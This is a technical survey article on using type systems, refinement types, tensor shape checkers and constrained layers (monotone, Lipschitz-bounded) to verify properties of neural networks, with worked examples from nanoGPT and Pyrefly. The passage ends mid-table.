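# Can Programming Languages and Type Systems Make Learned AI Components Easier to Verify?

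## What a type can say about a trained network

A type system is the part of a programming language that sorts values into kinds, such as whole numbers or text, and rejects a program that puts a value of one kind where another belongs. The compiler does this before the program runs, so one check covers every later run. Much software now contains neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Verifying a network means proving that it meets a precisely stated requirement on every input the requirement covers, while testing covers only the inputs someone tried. Programmers have used types for decades to get proofs of this sort about hand-written code, so types are a natural thing to try on networks. How much they can prove about a network depends on which parts of it a programmer wrote and which parts training produced.

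### A fixed program and its weights

The simplest networks are stacks of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, defines a layer by a matrix A, a vector b and an activation function. The layer takes a vector x, computes A·x + b, applies the activation function to the result and passes the output to the next layer. A common activation function is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The entries of A and b are the network's weights, which are learned during training.

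The program is short and fixed. It multiplies, adds, applies ReLU and repeats, and the weights determine what it computes. Bollig gives two networks that both take two numbers, pass them through three ReLU units and return one number. The first uses only the weights 1, −1 and 0 and computes exactly the larger of its inputs, because max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂ = max(x₁, x₂). The second has the same structure but weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and 0.97. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. These outputs are close to the maximum, but a reader can't tell from the structure how close they stay on other inputs without doing arithmetic with the weights.

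Training usually finds the weights by gradient descent. Someone supplies examples, each pairing an input with the desired output, and a loss function that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The training program works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The examples are finite in number, so a requirement about all inputs in some region goes beyond what the data contain. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) argues from this that learning from data does not remove the need for explicit specifications.

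### Types and contracts

A simple type records only the kind of a value. For example, `length : text → int` describes a function that takes text and returns a whole number. *Refinement Types* (Jhala and Vazou, 2020) lists errors that such types don't catch. A divisor of type `int` can still be zero, an index can point past the end of an array, and a sorting function can return a list of the right type in the wrong order.

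A dependent type can depend on values. With `multiply : Matrix m n → Matrix n p → Matrix m p`, the compiler rejects a product of two matrices whose sizes are incompatible. A refinement type is an ordinary type narrowed by a logical condition. For example, `int[v | 0 ≤ v]` is the type of non-negative integers. *Synchronous Programming with Refinement Types* (2024) classifies refinement types as a kind of dependent type. Refinement types are less expressive than full dependent types, but an algorithm can always decide whether their conditions hold if those conditions stay within certain logics.

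A contract consists of a precondition that the caller must meet and a postcondition that the component must then satisfy. For example, Jhala and Vazou give a function `inc` the type `x:nat → int[v | x < v]`, which means that it takes a non-negative integer x and returns an integer greater than x.

A refinement type checker reduces a program to formulas of the form "for every value, if p holds then q holds". For each formula, it uses an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula, to search for a value that makes p true and q false. If no such value exists for any of the formulas, the program passes. For example, if a function needs a number that is at least zero and the program supplies one that is above zero, the solver looks for a v where 0 < v holds but 0 ≤ v fails, and finds none. Verifying a network raises the same question of whether any value makes p true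 and q false.

### The verification problem

The usual specification for a network is a contract too. Write P for a condition on the input, Q for a condition on the output and f for the function the network computes. The verification problem is to decide whether

for every x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, concerns an aircraft collision-avoidance controller. Its networks take five measurements, among them the distance to another aircraft and the relative speeds, and return one of five advisories. In one of the original properties, P says that the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, and Q says that the advisory is something other than "clear of conflict". Once someone has translated "directly ahead" into intervals on the five measurements, the property is ready for a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a given network meets a specification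 or finds an input that breaks it. (Some verifiers also output a certificate, from which a small independent checker can confirm the result.)

A verifier looks for an x with P(x) true and Q(f(x)) false. This is the refinement type checker's question over again, with one large difference: the formula now has to contain f, weights and all. Jhala and Vazou's checker can treat a function it does not understand as a black box, about which the solver knows only that equal inputs give equal outputs. For a network that knowledge is nearly worthless. Bollig shows how to write the network out instead. Each ReLU unit with weighted sum z and output y becomes the condition

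(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z),

and the whole network becomes one long formula in linear arithmetic. So for ReLU networks an algorithm can always settle the question, at least in exact arithmetic. The trouble is the "or". Every unit offers two cases, n units offer up to 2ⁿ combinations, and Bollig proves that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network.

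In practice, verifiers avoid most of the combinations, and people run these tools on sizeable networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks with networks of about a hundred to 138 million parameters, while large language models have billions. A network can appear in a benchmark even if no tool can verify it.

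Besides scale, the other obstacle is that someone has to be able to write Q. Bollig gives the example of a classifier of animal pictures, which is correct if it labels dogs as dogs. Nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a dog, and anyone who could would have little need for the network. People can state partial requirements, such as that an output stays in a range, that a loan decision ignores gender, or that a small change to a picture doesn't change its label.

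### Robustness as a refinement type

The last of these requirements is robustness, and it is the most studied property in the field. Cordeiro and colleagues define it around a chosen input x̂, say one particular photograph:

for every x: ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

The double bars denote the distance between two vectors, and ε and δ are small constants. In words, any input within ε of x̂ gives an output within δ of the output for x̂.

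Cordeiro and colleagues remark that a programming language researcher can read this as a refinement type. The left side of the arrow is a condition on the input alone. On the right side f(x̂) is a fixed vector, which one can compute once and call c, so what remains is a condition on the output alone. Attach each condition to the type it restricts and the formula becomes

f : {x : ℝᵐ | ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε} → {y : ℝⁿ | ‖c − y‖ ≤ δ}.

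This is an ordinary function type from m numbers to n numbers, with restrictions on both the inputs and the outputs. A function has this type exactly when the robustness formula is true of it. Because c comes from the weights, retraining may change both the function and the type it should have.

Some properties need more than one condition on the input and one on the output. For example, if the loan decision computed by f must not depend on gender, then two applicants who differ only in gender must get the same answer. This property relates two runs of f. A type can still express it, but only if its conditions can refer to f applied to a second input.

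Researchers have tried the refinement reading in working languages. *Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)* (2019) describes a robustness statement for a perceptron, a network with a single unit, in F\*, a language that combines dependent types with an SMT solver. The statement covers inputs within 0.3 of the value 1. In *Neural networks, secure by construction* (2020), Kokke, Komendantskaya and colleagues built libraries for F\* and Liquid Haskell that let users write "robust" into a network's type and leave the proof to the solver. The libraries were convenient to use, but the SMT solvers did not scale to the networks people wanted to verify. This is roughly what one should expect. Writing the property as a type makes it easier to state and to connect with the rest of a program, but a person or a solver still has to do the arithmetic over the weights.

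### One shape, two networks

A network with two weights is enough to show where types for networks part ways. Let

f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x)

and require that f(x) ≤ 1 whenever x lies between 0 and 1. With the weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 0.5) the network computes 0.5x on that interval. The largest output is 0.5 and the requirement holds. With the weights (1, 3) it computes 3x, which passes 1 as soon as x passes ⅓ and reaches 3 at the end of the interval.

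Both networks take one number and return one number, through one hidden unit. A shape type, which records the dimensions of a tensor (an array of numbers), is therefore the same for both, so a checker that uses only shapes cannot accept the first and reject the second. The field's standard query language also separates shapes from conditions on values. In the version set out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), a network's declaration gives the number type and shape of its inputs and outputs and deliberately refers to no particular model. Conditions on the values go into separate assertions, which a verifier must check against an actual file of weights.

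This network is small enough to work out exactly which weights are acceptable. If w₁ is zero or negative, ReLU returns 0 on the whole interval, so the requirement holds but the network is useless. If w₁ is positive, f(x) = w₁·w₂·x, and the requirement holds exactly when w₁·w₂ ≤ 1. The acceptable weights therefore form only part of the plane of possible weights, while the shape type allows the whole plane.

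Training can move the weights out of that region. Suppose it starts from the weights (1, 0.5) and uses a single example, with a target output of 0.6 at x = 0.2. This example respects the limit of 1. The first two steps of gradient descent, with squared error as the loss and a step size of 1, are shown below. The weights (1, 3), which fit the example perfectly, are included for comparison.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | f(0.2) | f(1) | f(x) ≤ 1 on [0, 1]? |
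|---|---|---|---|
| Start: (1, 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.50 | yes |
| After one step: (1.1, 0.7) | 0.15 | 0.77 | yes |
| After two steps: (1.22, 0.90) | 0.22 | 1.10 | no |
| Perfect fit: (1, 3) | 0.60 | 3.00 | no |

The loss falls at each step, and the output on the training example never comes near 1. A proof made at the start would have been correct, but two steps later it would have applied only to the network's old weights.

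A guarantee like f(x) ≤ 1 is weight-dependent, meaning that it concerns one trained network and someone must check it again whenever the weights change. For example, the ACAS Xu benchmark in the 2026 competition had 45 networks, 10 specifications and 186 separate instances to check, because Ladner and colleagues define each instance to include a particular network.

A weight-independent guarantee holds whatever values the weights take, so a compiler can check it before training starts. Shape types give such guarantees, but properties of the function a network computes can also be weight-independent. For example, it follows from the program text alone that the small network above returns 0 at x = 0 for every choice of w₁ and w₂, because its layers add no constant and ReLU(0) = 0.

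Similar notation can express both weight-independent and weight-dependent guarantees. A guarantee is weight-dependent if its condition can change from true to false when only the weights change. *Refty* (2022) applies refinement types to the settings that define a network's architecture. One of its conditions keeps the kernel of a convolution, the small window that slides across an image, from being so large that the output would have no height or width left. That condition is weight-independent. The robustness types of Kokke and colleagues look much the same but are weight-dependent.

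### What a guarantee can limit

Suppose a heating controller uses f to set a valve, and an opening above 1 damages the boiler. An engineer could prove that f itself never exceeds 1 with its final weights, and repeat the proof after each round of training. She could instead have the surrounding code replace any output above 1 with 1. This protects the boiler whatever the weights are, but it does not prove that the network is any good. With the weights (1, 3), for example, the valve would stay at its limit for every x above ⅓. She could also restrict what the controller can do by giving it a capability (a program value whose possession permits an action) for this valve and nothing else in the building, so that even a badly wrong output could not unlock a door.

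A language-level technique's guarantee may limit the function computed, the code around it, or the effects that the output can have. Which of these it limits matters most where the postcondition Q is hardest to write. An AI agent, for example, is a language model whose output triggers actions such as editing files or sending messages. Nobody has a postcondition for "gave a sensible answer", but "changed no file outside this directory" is easy to state, and a programming language can enforce it without inspecting the model's weights.

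## Tensor shape types

A neural network multiplies, adds and rearranges tensors, and most of these operations work only if the dimensions match. For example, multiplying a 2 by 3 matrix by a 3 by 4 matrix gives a 2 by 4 matrix, but multiplying it by a 4 by 3 matrix is undefined. PyTorch, a widely used Python library for building networks, stops with an error when it reaches an undefined product, which may be hours into a run. With shape types, a checker can find the mismatch before the program starts, regardless of the network's weights.

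### How often shapes go wrong

In a typical example from *DeepGroundRepair* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a PyTorch network that flattens a tensor into one row of numbers and passes it to a fully connected layer. The program created the layer for 512 · 7 · 7 = 25,088 numbers, but the row had 401,408. Python reported the error at the line that uses the layer, although the wrong number was in a different method, the one that creates the layer.

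In an earlier study, the same group examined 3,677 failures in deep learning programs that eight language models had written. On average, shape mismatches made up 77.34% of the execution failures. This share doesn't measure how many programs crash, and it excludes mistakes that produce a wrong answer without crashing.

The evidence on human-written code is older and harder to interpret. In *CheckedShapes*, a course project at the University of Washington, Pock, Taruno and Xu cite a 2019 study by Islam and colleagues as finding that shape errors were 45% of the observed bugs in code for TensorFlow, another deep learning library. Studies also classify bugs differently. *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs* (2024) uses five classes, one of which covers both wrong tensor shapes and invalid input data.

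Some tensor shapes are wrong only because they differ from what someone wanted. *Deep-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for generated deep learning code, lists a case where the prompt asks for a layer with input shape (64, 128) and the program builds one for (128, 64). If the rest of the program fits the wrong layer, a type checker can find the mistake only when someone has written the requested shape in an annotation.

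### How Pyrefly follows dimensions

Programmers usually track tensor shapes in comments beside the code. Pyrefly, Meta's type checker for Python, can now infer many of these shapes. Pyrefly's *Talk: Tensor Shapes in the Type System*, given at a Python conference in 2026, presented the method when it covered only PyTorch. The current documentation, Pyrefly's *Tensor Shapes*, also covers NumPy and JAX, two other Python libraries for array computation, and still calls the feature experimental.

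In a small example from the documentation, `features` has type `Tensor[[1000, 3]]`, for 1,000 observations of three quantities, and `coefficients` has type `Tensor[[3, 1]]`. Pyrefly infers that their product, a column of predictions, has type `Tensor[[1000, 1]]`. If the program then joins the predictions to the features as a fourth column, the result has type `Tensor[[1000, 4]]`. Pyrefly rejects a coefficient matrix whose first dimension is not 3.

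Most model code has to work for many sizes, so a dimension can also be a symbol or an arithmetic expression on symbols. A fully connected layer that turns N numbers into M numbers accepts a `Tensor[[*Xs, N]]` and returns a `Tensor[[*Xs, M]]`, where `*Xs` stands for any number of leading dimensions. In Ma and colleagues' example, N is 25,088, so the layer can't take a tensor whose last dimension is 401,408.

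The symbols get into the types through ordinary integers in the program. Pyrefly's *Shape Types* describes `Int[N]` as the type of an integer whose value is N. If `a` has type `Int[A]` and `b` has type `Int[B]`, then `a * b` has type `Int[A * B]`, and a tensor created with that size gets the dimension A * B. If one of the factors is a plain `int`, Pyrefly does not track the product.

To check a call, Pyrefly must decide whether two such expressions are equal. It simplifies both by fixed rules and then compares them symbol by symbol. For example, it turns `(H - 1) * 2 + 2` into `H * 2`, and `2 * C // 2` into `C`, where `//` means division that drops the remainder. The developers decided early on not to put a solver into the type checker, so Pyrefly does not check whether any X satisfies an equation such as 13 = X + 6.

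Pyrefly sometimes reports an error in a correct program. For example, it does not simplify `N * (X // N)` to `X`, because the two are equal only when N divides X (10 · (768 // 10) is 760). In many models the programmer knows that N divides X, but Pyrefly cannot use this knowledge yet, and the documentation advises programmers to suppress the error with a comment. As a possible remedy, the talk mentions letting programmers declare divisibility along with the symbol.

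For many operators, such as a sum along one axis, the shape of the result depends on an argument, so a fixed pattern of symbols is not enough. For these operators the developers write shape functions, which are short programs in a small subset of Python that compute the output shape from the input shape and the arguments, without any data. Pyrefly's *Contributing to Tensor Shape Support* shows the one for sums and similar reductions. Given the shape [1000, 3] and axis 1, it returns [1000], or [1000, 1] if the caller sets the option `keepdim`. According to the talk, this subset of Python can describe the vast majority of PyTorch's thousands of operators.

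The difference between [1000] and [1000, 1] matters because of broadcasting, the rule by which these libraries combine tensors of different shapes. The library lines the two shapes up from the right and stretches any dimension that is missing or has size 1. For example, *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types* (Suwa and Igarashi, 2026) adds tensors of shapes [5, 3, 1, 10] and [3, 4, 10] to get [5, 3, 4, 10]. If a program subtracts 1,000 correct answers of shape [1000] from predictions of shape [1000, 1], the result has shape [1000, 1000] and contains a million differences instead of the thousand the programmer wanted. The program doesn't crash, and if it averages the squares, it still gets a single number, as it should for a loss, so training continues with the wrong loss. A shape checker can infer [1000, 1000] and show it in the editor, but it will report an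 error only if the program states or needs a different shape.

Where Pyrefly can't work out a shape, it falls back on Python's `Any`, a type that is compatible with everything. Some shapes can't be known in advance, for instance when the number of tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) depends on the data. Pyrefly's own limits can also leave a shape unknown. If a shape function for NumPy or JAX uses a construct that the small language doesn't support, every call to the operator it describes gets an unknown type, and Pyrefly prints no message at the call. Pyrefly shows no shape errors in the mode it uses when a project has no type-checker configuration. So a clean result covers only the parts of a program where Pyrefly knows the shapes. The shape functions belong to the trusted base, the software and hardware that must be correct for a guarantee to hold, because a wrong function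 leads to wrong types.

### The attention block of nanoGPT

The talk's main example is nanoGPT, a small language model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote for teaching. The hardest part to follow is attention, the step in which each token collects information from other tokens. The model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies queries by keys to get a score for each pair of tokens, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and uses the weights to average the values. The model runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

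In the types below, B is the number of texts in a batch, T the number of tokens in each text, NEmbedding the number of entries in a token's vector and NHead the number of heads. The last column gives the sizes for B = 2, T = 5, NEmbedding = 768 and NHead = 12.

| Step | Shape in the type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | [B, T, NEmbedding] | 2, 5, 768 |
| After the layer `c_attn` | [B, T, 3 * NEmbedding] | 2, 5, 2304 |
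| Queries, keys and values after the split (each) | [B, T, NEmbedding] | 2, 5, 768 |
| The same, divided among the heads | [B, NHead, T, NEmbedding // NHead] | 2, 12, 5, 64 |
| Scores | [B, NHead, T, T] | 2, 12, 5, 5 |
| Weights after softmax | [B, NHead, T, T] | 2, 12, 5, 5 |
| Averaged values | [B, NHead, T, NEmbedding // NHead] | 2, 12, 5, 64 |
| Heads side by side again | [B, T, NEmbedding] | 2, 5, 768 |

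One layer computes all three vectors together, so its output has a dimension of `3 * NEmbedding`. The program then splits this dimension into pieces of length `NEmbedding`. Pyrefly's rule that `(a * b) // b` equals `a` is enough to show that there are three pieces. The split therefore returns a tuple of three tensors, and Python's ordinary typing rules apply to the line that assigns them to three variables. If someone changed the 3 in the layer to a 2, that line would no longer type-check.

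The last row runs into the divisibility problem. The concatenated heads hold `NHead * (NEmbedding // NHead)` numbers per token, which Pyrefly can't reduce to `NEmbedding`. But for the final size, nanoGPT reuses a number it read from the input at the start. That number has type `Int[NEmbedding]`, so the output gets the expected type. Whether Pyrefly can track a model's shapes thus depends partly on how the programmer wrote the code.

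The programmer annotates the boundaries of functions and classes, and Pyrefly infers most of the rest. The lead developer annotated nanoGPT by hand, then had AI agents do the same for a range of other open-source models. According to the talk, the models needed very few suppressed errors on average. Pyrefly's instructions for agents state that a first pass usually gets 80–90% of the way and that most models are done after two or three passes. This is good evidence that the notation fits real models, but weaker evidence about how well Pyrefly catches bugs, since the talk has no figures on how many errors it finds or misses.

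### Run-time checks, proofs and concrete sizes

The most popular alternative in Python is jaxtyping, a library whose annotations look much like shape types. Its documentation gives the two inputs of a matrix product the shapes `"dim1 dim2"` and `"dim2 dim3"`. Another package, such as typeguard or beartype, then compares the actual sizes each time the program calls the function. This works even for shapes that depend on data, because every size is known by then. But it covers only the calls the program makes, and a mismatch late in a long run still wastes the run. Programmers can combine runtime and static checks, since Pyrefly accepts jaxtyping's notation and can check it without running the program.

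Several research languages check shapes before the program runs, and Suwa and Igarashi compare them on one function. The function takes matrices A, B and C, stacks B on top of C on top of another copy of B, and multiplies A by the stack. If B has m rows and C has k rows, both with n columns, the stack has m + k + m rows, so A must have that many columns. Suppose the programmer has written A's number of columns as k + 2m.

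A language with dependent types can express all of this, but the compiler has to be convinced that m + k + m and k + 2m are the same number for every m and k. In a language like Idris, the programmer proves this as a small lemma and tells the compiler where to use it. The reward is a guarantee for all sizes at once. Suwa and Igarashi object that such proofs make software awkward to change, since a slight edit to the program can require nearly complete revision of its proofs. (TorchLean, a machine learning framework inside the proof assistant Lean, and Vehicle, a specification language for networks, also put dimensions into their tensor types.)

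With refinement types, an SMT solver can do the proof. GraTen, which Hattori, Kobayashi and Sato published in 2023, checks OCaml programs this way. One of its types, {ν : Tensor | ν.shape = [m, n]}, describes tensors of shape [m, n], and another fixes only the number of dimensions. For the stacked matrices, the solver could show that m + k + m equals k + 2m, so the programmer would need no lemma. GraTen is also gradual, so programmers can leave some types imprecise. In Suwa and Igarashi's view, the general drawback of solvers is that their running time is unpredictable, and a small change to a property can make a check much slower.

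This equation needs neither a lemma nor a solver, because simplification rules that collect like terms turn both sides into k + 2m. Pyrefly's approach depends on most equations in real models being about this easy.

Suwa and Igarashi's own method needs neither proofs nor simplification, because it compares sizes only once they are known numbers. They divide the program into two stages. The first runs at compile time, takes the sizes as inputs and generates the code for the second, which does the tensor computation. Wherever two types have to agree, the compiler inserts a check into the first stage. Suppose A should have 4 rows, and k = 1, m = 2 and n = 3. The check computes 2 + 1 + 2 and 1 + 2 · 2, gets 5 both times and passes. The generated code accepts a 4 by 5, a 2 by 3 and a 1 by 3 matrix and returns a 4 by 3 matrix. Broadcasting becomes simple too, since an ordinary function can compute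 the common shape from two lists of numbers.

They prove that if the first stage finishes, the generated code contains no shape mismatch. The proof covers their core language but not yet Horsea, the more convenient language built on top of it, in which programmers can leave out most of the shape arguments. The guarantee also applies only to the sizes the code was generated for, so they recommend the method to people who write particular models, and say that people who write tensor libraries need proofs that hold for every size. If a size becomes known only at run time, as with images that users upload, the program can generate and check the code at that point. A mismatch is still possible then, but the check usually finds it before the heavy computation starts.

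To see whether realistic programs fit this scheme, Suwa and Igarashi translated 10 example programs from ocaml-torch, a version of PyTorch for OCaml, into Horsea. The programs are between 17 and 321 lines long and include image classifiers and a small GPT. Together they have 475 shape arguments that a programmer may leave out, and the checker inferred 429 of them (about 90%). Programmers had to supply the other 46, mostly where the programs pass functions to other functions. The examples come from a single source and were translated by hand, but they support the method's assumption that few shapes in typical programs depend on data.

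A checker that compares numeric sizes can miss a shape error when different dimensions happen to have the same size. Pock and colleagues give an attention function that multiplies `query` by `key.T`, the transpose of the keys. It works for single matrices with n rows and d columns. For a batch of b matrices, PyTorch's transpose reverses all three dimensions, turning (b, n, d) into (d, n, b), and the product normally fails. But if b, n and d are all 8, the function runs and returns wrong numbers. A numeric check would pass at either run time or compile time, because it compares 8 with 8. A checker that keeps b, n and d as separate symbols does not assume they are equal, so it can reject the product.

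### Does shape checking need the whole program?

Some researchers think types are the wrong tool for checking tensor shapes. Pock and colleagues, following a 2020 paper on TensorFlow by Lagouvardos and colleagues, argue that a typed version of such a library would either need a lot of help from programmers for sound reasoning or have to make its operators less flexible. Lagouvardos and colleagues instead analyse the whole program at once and follow actual shapes from call to call. If two different shapes can reach the same function, their analysis keeps both and checks the function for each. A type checker examines the function by itself, using only the annotations, and has to show that the body is right for every shape they allow.

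Pock and colleagues initially hoped to refute this. They translated PyTorch code into Lean and tried to have Lean prove that the shapes match, but this failed on batched matrix multiplication. That operation takes tensors of shapes v ++ [m, n] and v ++ [n, d], where v is any list of leading dimensions and ++ joins two lists. A person can easily see that v is [3] for the shapes [3, 2, 4] and [3, 4, 5], but Lean's type checker doesn't search for such a v, and their attempts to automate the proof failed even on simple cases. They concluded that shape checking should be an analysis of the whole program.

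Pyrefly's results count against that conclusion. The scores in nanoGPT come from a batched multiplication with two leading dimensions, B and NHead, and Pyrefly infers their type without looking at the rest of the program. One way to do this without solving for v is to have a shape function remove the last two entries from each list and compare what remains. Pock and colleagues suggest that a tool built specifically for shapes could succeed. Their experiment therefore shows only that Lean's general machinery is a poor fit for the problem.

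Lagouvardos and colleagues' argument holds up better. Pyrefly does need programmers to annotate boundaries and sometimes restructure code. For example, if the shape of each item in a list depends on its position, putting the items in the list usually loses their shapes, and an annotation has to restore them. Pyrefly's checking also isn't sound for the whole program, because `Any` and suppressed errors leave some code unchecked. Leaving that code unchecked keeps the operators flexible and the annotations bearable.

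Whole-program tools also have gaps. PyTea, which Pock and colleagues describe, follows every path through a PyTorch program and sends the resulting conditions to a solver. It unrolls all loops, so it can't handle a loop without a fixed bound. It also needs a complete program, while a type checker can examine a layer that nobody has used yet. Types seem like a reasonable choice for everyday work on a model, and AI agents can now do much of the annotating. Following the actual sizes is the more direct way to guarantee that one particular training run will never hit a shape error, and Suwa and Igarashi's method does something similar within a typed language.

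### Softmax along the wrong axis

Shape types can't tell a well-trained network from a badly trained one, and they also miss some mistakes in the program itself, such as applying softmax along the wrong axis. For scores s₁, …, sₙ, softmax returns the numbers

exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)),

which are positive and add up to 1. In a score matrix, row i contains the scores that token i gives to all the tokens, so the program must apply softmax to each row. In PyTorch the programmer chooses the axis with the argument `dim`, and a single wrong number there makes the program apply softmax to each column.

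Take two tokens with the score matrix [[0, ln 3], [0, 0]]. The exponentials are [[1, 3], [1, 1]]. Dividing each row by its sum, and then each column by its sum, gives:

| | Softmax over rows | Softmax over columns |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for token 1 | (1/4, 3/4) | (1/2, 3/4) |
| Weights for token 2 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/4) |

Both results are 2 by 2 matrices. In nanoGPT, both would have the type `Tensor[[B, NHead, T, T]]`, because softmax never changes the shape of its input. The next step multiplies the weights by the values, and the shapes match there too. But in the wrong version, the weights for token 1 add up to 5/4 and those for token 2 add up to 3/4. If both tokens have the value 4, every average must be 4, but the wrong version returns 5 for token 1 and 3 for token 2.

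The mistake has a worse effect in a language model. Before applying softmax, nanoGPT sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity so that no token can use information from the text after it. Softmax over the wrong axis sums each column, which includes the scores that later tokens give, so an early token's weights depend on what comes later. The network could use this information to predict the next token during training, but there is no later text when it generates.

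Separate symbols for the two axes, say TQuery and TKey, would let a checker catch a mistaken transpose of the score matrix. They would not catch a softmax over the wrong axis, because the output has the same two dimensions either way. To rule that out, a type would have to record that each row sums to 1. This is a condition on the tensor's values, but softmax over the correct axis satisfies it for any finite scores, and so for any weights that produce them.

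## Layers and training steps whose properties hold for any weights

A softmax layer limits the values it outputs as well as their shape, whatever the network's weights are. Programmers can get other guarantees that hold for any weights by building a network from layers that have the desired property by construction.

### Monotone networks

A bank may want a credit score that never falls when an applicant's income rises and everything else stays the same. A function is monotone if raising an input never lowers the output. A network is monotone if its weight matrices contain no negative numbers and its activation functions never decrease, as is the case with ReLU. If x ≤ y in every coordinate and W has no negative entries, then Wx ≤ Wy. Adding the same vector b to both sides preserves the order, and so does applying a non-decreasing activation function. Each layer therefore preserves the order,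 so the whole network does too. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses this argument for a more elaborate architecture.

Gradient descent can run as usual because the program stores an ordinary matrix M, which training may change freely, and multiplies by the absolute values of M's entries. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes a version in which the programmer chooses which inputs this applies to, so a score can be monotone in income but not in age. It traces the basic idea to a 1993 paper by Archer and Wang.

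Monotonicity also makes other properties easier to check. Suppose f(x) must be at most 1 whenever x lies between 0 and 1. In general, a verifier has to consider the whole interval, but if f is monotone, its largest output is at x = 1, so evaluating f there is enough. The same holds for a hundred inputs, each with its own interval, because the largest output occurs where every input is at its maximum. The verifier doesn't have to consider the 2ⁿ combinations of ReLU cases. Whether f meets the requirement still depends on its weights, but checking it again after training takes almost no computation.

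However, the simplest monotone networks can't represent every monotone function. ReLU is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, and a ReLU network with non-negative weights can compute only convex functions. It can't approximate a score that rises with income and then levels off, such as min(x, 1). *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function if they alternate between an activation function such as ReLU and its mirror image, which for ReLU is min(z, 0). The mirror image can express the example score, since min(x, 1) = 1 + min(x − 1, 0).

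### Lipschitz-bounded layers

Robustness requires that small changes to the input have small effects on the output. A function f is L-Lipschitz if ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′, so L limits how much f can magnify a change. If one layer f has constant K and the next layer g has constant L, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖
≤ L · K · ‖x − x′‖.

The constants of successive layers therefore multiply. For example, three layers with constant 2 give a network with L = 8. ReLU has constant 1. The constant of a matrix layer is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

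A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest. The margin is the winner's lead over the runner-up. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), states that no change to the input smaller than margin/(√2 · L) can alter the answer. The √2 appears because moving the output vector a distance d can lower the winner's score by d/√2 and raise the runner-up's by the same amount, which closes the gap by √2 · d. For a margin of 0.5, the certified Euclidean radius is 0.5/(√2 · 8), or about 0.044, when L = 8, and about 0.354 when L = 1.

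The radius depends on the margin as well as L. Dividing all the first network's scores by 8 would lower L to 1, but it would also cut the margin to 0.0625 and leave the radius at 0.044. Training therefore has to produce large margins while L stays fixed. Even a large margin can disappear after a small change to the picture. For one picture, Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 but lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24. L is the same for any weights, but the radius depends on the weights and the picture. Computing the radius takes only one run of the network, whereas a verifier would have to search.

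Programmers have several ways to keep L small. A penalty in the loss function pushes the weights towards matrices with constant 1 but doesn't guarantee that they reach them. A parameterised layer stores unconstrained numbers θ and multiplies its input by a matrix Φ(θ) whose spectral norm is at most 1 for every θ. For example, exp(θ − θᵀ) is always orthogonal, so it preserves the length of every vector. An optimiser can also start from orthogonal matrices and keep them orthogonal at every step. This guarantee comes from the training program, so it doesn't cover other weights loaded into the same layers.

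Orthogonal matrices are popular because the product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the opposite. Each has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The usual method of computing the spectral norm approaches it from below, so a program that stops early underestimates L and certifies too large a radius.

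### What a small Lipschitz constant costs

For images, the loss of accuracy has shrunk but is still large. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters, using an optimiser that keeps the weight matrices close to orthogonal and makes them exactly orthogonal after each pass through the data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the best network classified 92.7% of test pictures correctly, and 81.7% were both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 36/255. That radius, about 0.14, corresponds to changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 steps out of 255.

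On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, their largest network reached 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at that radius. Ordinary networks have exceeded 80% accuracy for years. A second network, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. Earlier Lipschitz networks had reached 14.2% certified accuracy at this radius, so larger models help. But doubling the size from one to two billion parameters added only about one percentage point.

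Language models are harder still, because attention has no Lipschitz constant. Its scores multiply the input by itself, so, like x², they grow more steeply as the input gets larger. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the transformer, the architecture of most language models, to avoid this problem. They scaled the attention scores down, replaced the usual addition of each block's output to its input with a weighted average, and removed the normalisation layers. After every training step, they also limited a rescaled spectral norm of each weight matrix to a chosen maximum. For one of their methods, they proved that the limit holds throughout training, provided the optimiser's steps have a known size.

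They then trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text. Accuracy is the share of tokens in unseen text that the model predicted correctly.

| Maximum weight norm | Proven Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (ordinary transformer) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
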